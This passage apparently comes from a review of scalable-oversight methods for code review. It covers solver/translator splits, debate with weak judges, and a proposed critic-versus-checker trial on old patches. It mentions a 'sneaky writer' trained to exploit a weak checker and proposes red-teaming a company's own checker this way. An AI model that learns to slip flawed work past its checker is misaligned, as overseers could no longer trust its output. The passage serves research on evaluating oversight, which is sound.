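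Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the writer's job between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a small checker can follow it, keeping the same final answer. The solutions were right 57.0% of the time before translation and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's. The single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The experiment used a writer with 7 billion parameters and a checker with 1.5 billion, and did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

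The same division of labour would be harder with code. A program can check that a translated mathematics solution keeps the final answer by comparing two numbers. A clearer version of a patch is faithful only if it behaves like the original on every input, which tests can't establish. A company could avoid this problem by shipping the translated patch, so that the checker reviews the code that will run, but any mistake by the translator would then become a defect in the shipped code.

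### How code review differs from the experiments

Nearly all of these methods depend on known answers. Burns's small teacher model learned from correct labels, Kirchner's checker and writer needed them in every round of training, and Engels's code game used existing tests. A new patch has no known answers, so a company would have to apply the methods to old tasks whose defects engineers have since found.

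The judges in these experiments also mostly had all the information they needed but lacked skill. In code review, a checker often lacks information too, because the writer has searched the repository while the checker may see only the changed lines. Kenton's reading tasks are closer to this. Debate helped most judges there, and a tool confirmed that the debaters' quotes were genuine, but every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article directly. This is a reason for a company to give even a weak checker access to the repository before paying for stronger models to debate in front of it.

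A company can easily use its own code to test for the two conditions that Elasky's team identified. It could take a few hundred old patches whose defects are known, have the strong critic and the weak checker judge them separately, and then have the checker judge them again with the critic's comments. If the critic alone is no better than the checker, the team's results suggest that the critic's comments won't help. If the critic is much better, the company should also find out whether the checker adds anything to the critic's verdict.

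Such a trial would not test either model against a writer that has learned to exploit the checker, as Kirchner's sneaky writer did. To do that, the company would have to train a writer against its own checker and count how many of the resulting flaws the checker misses.
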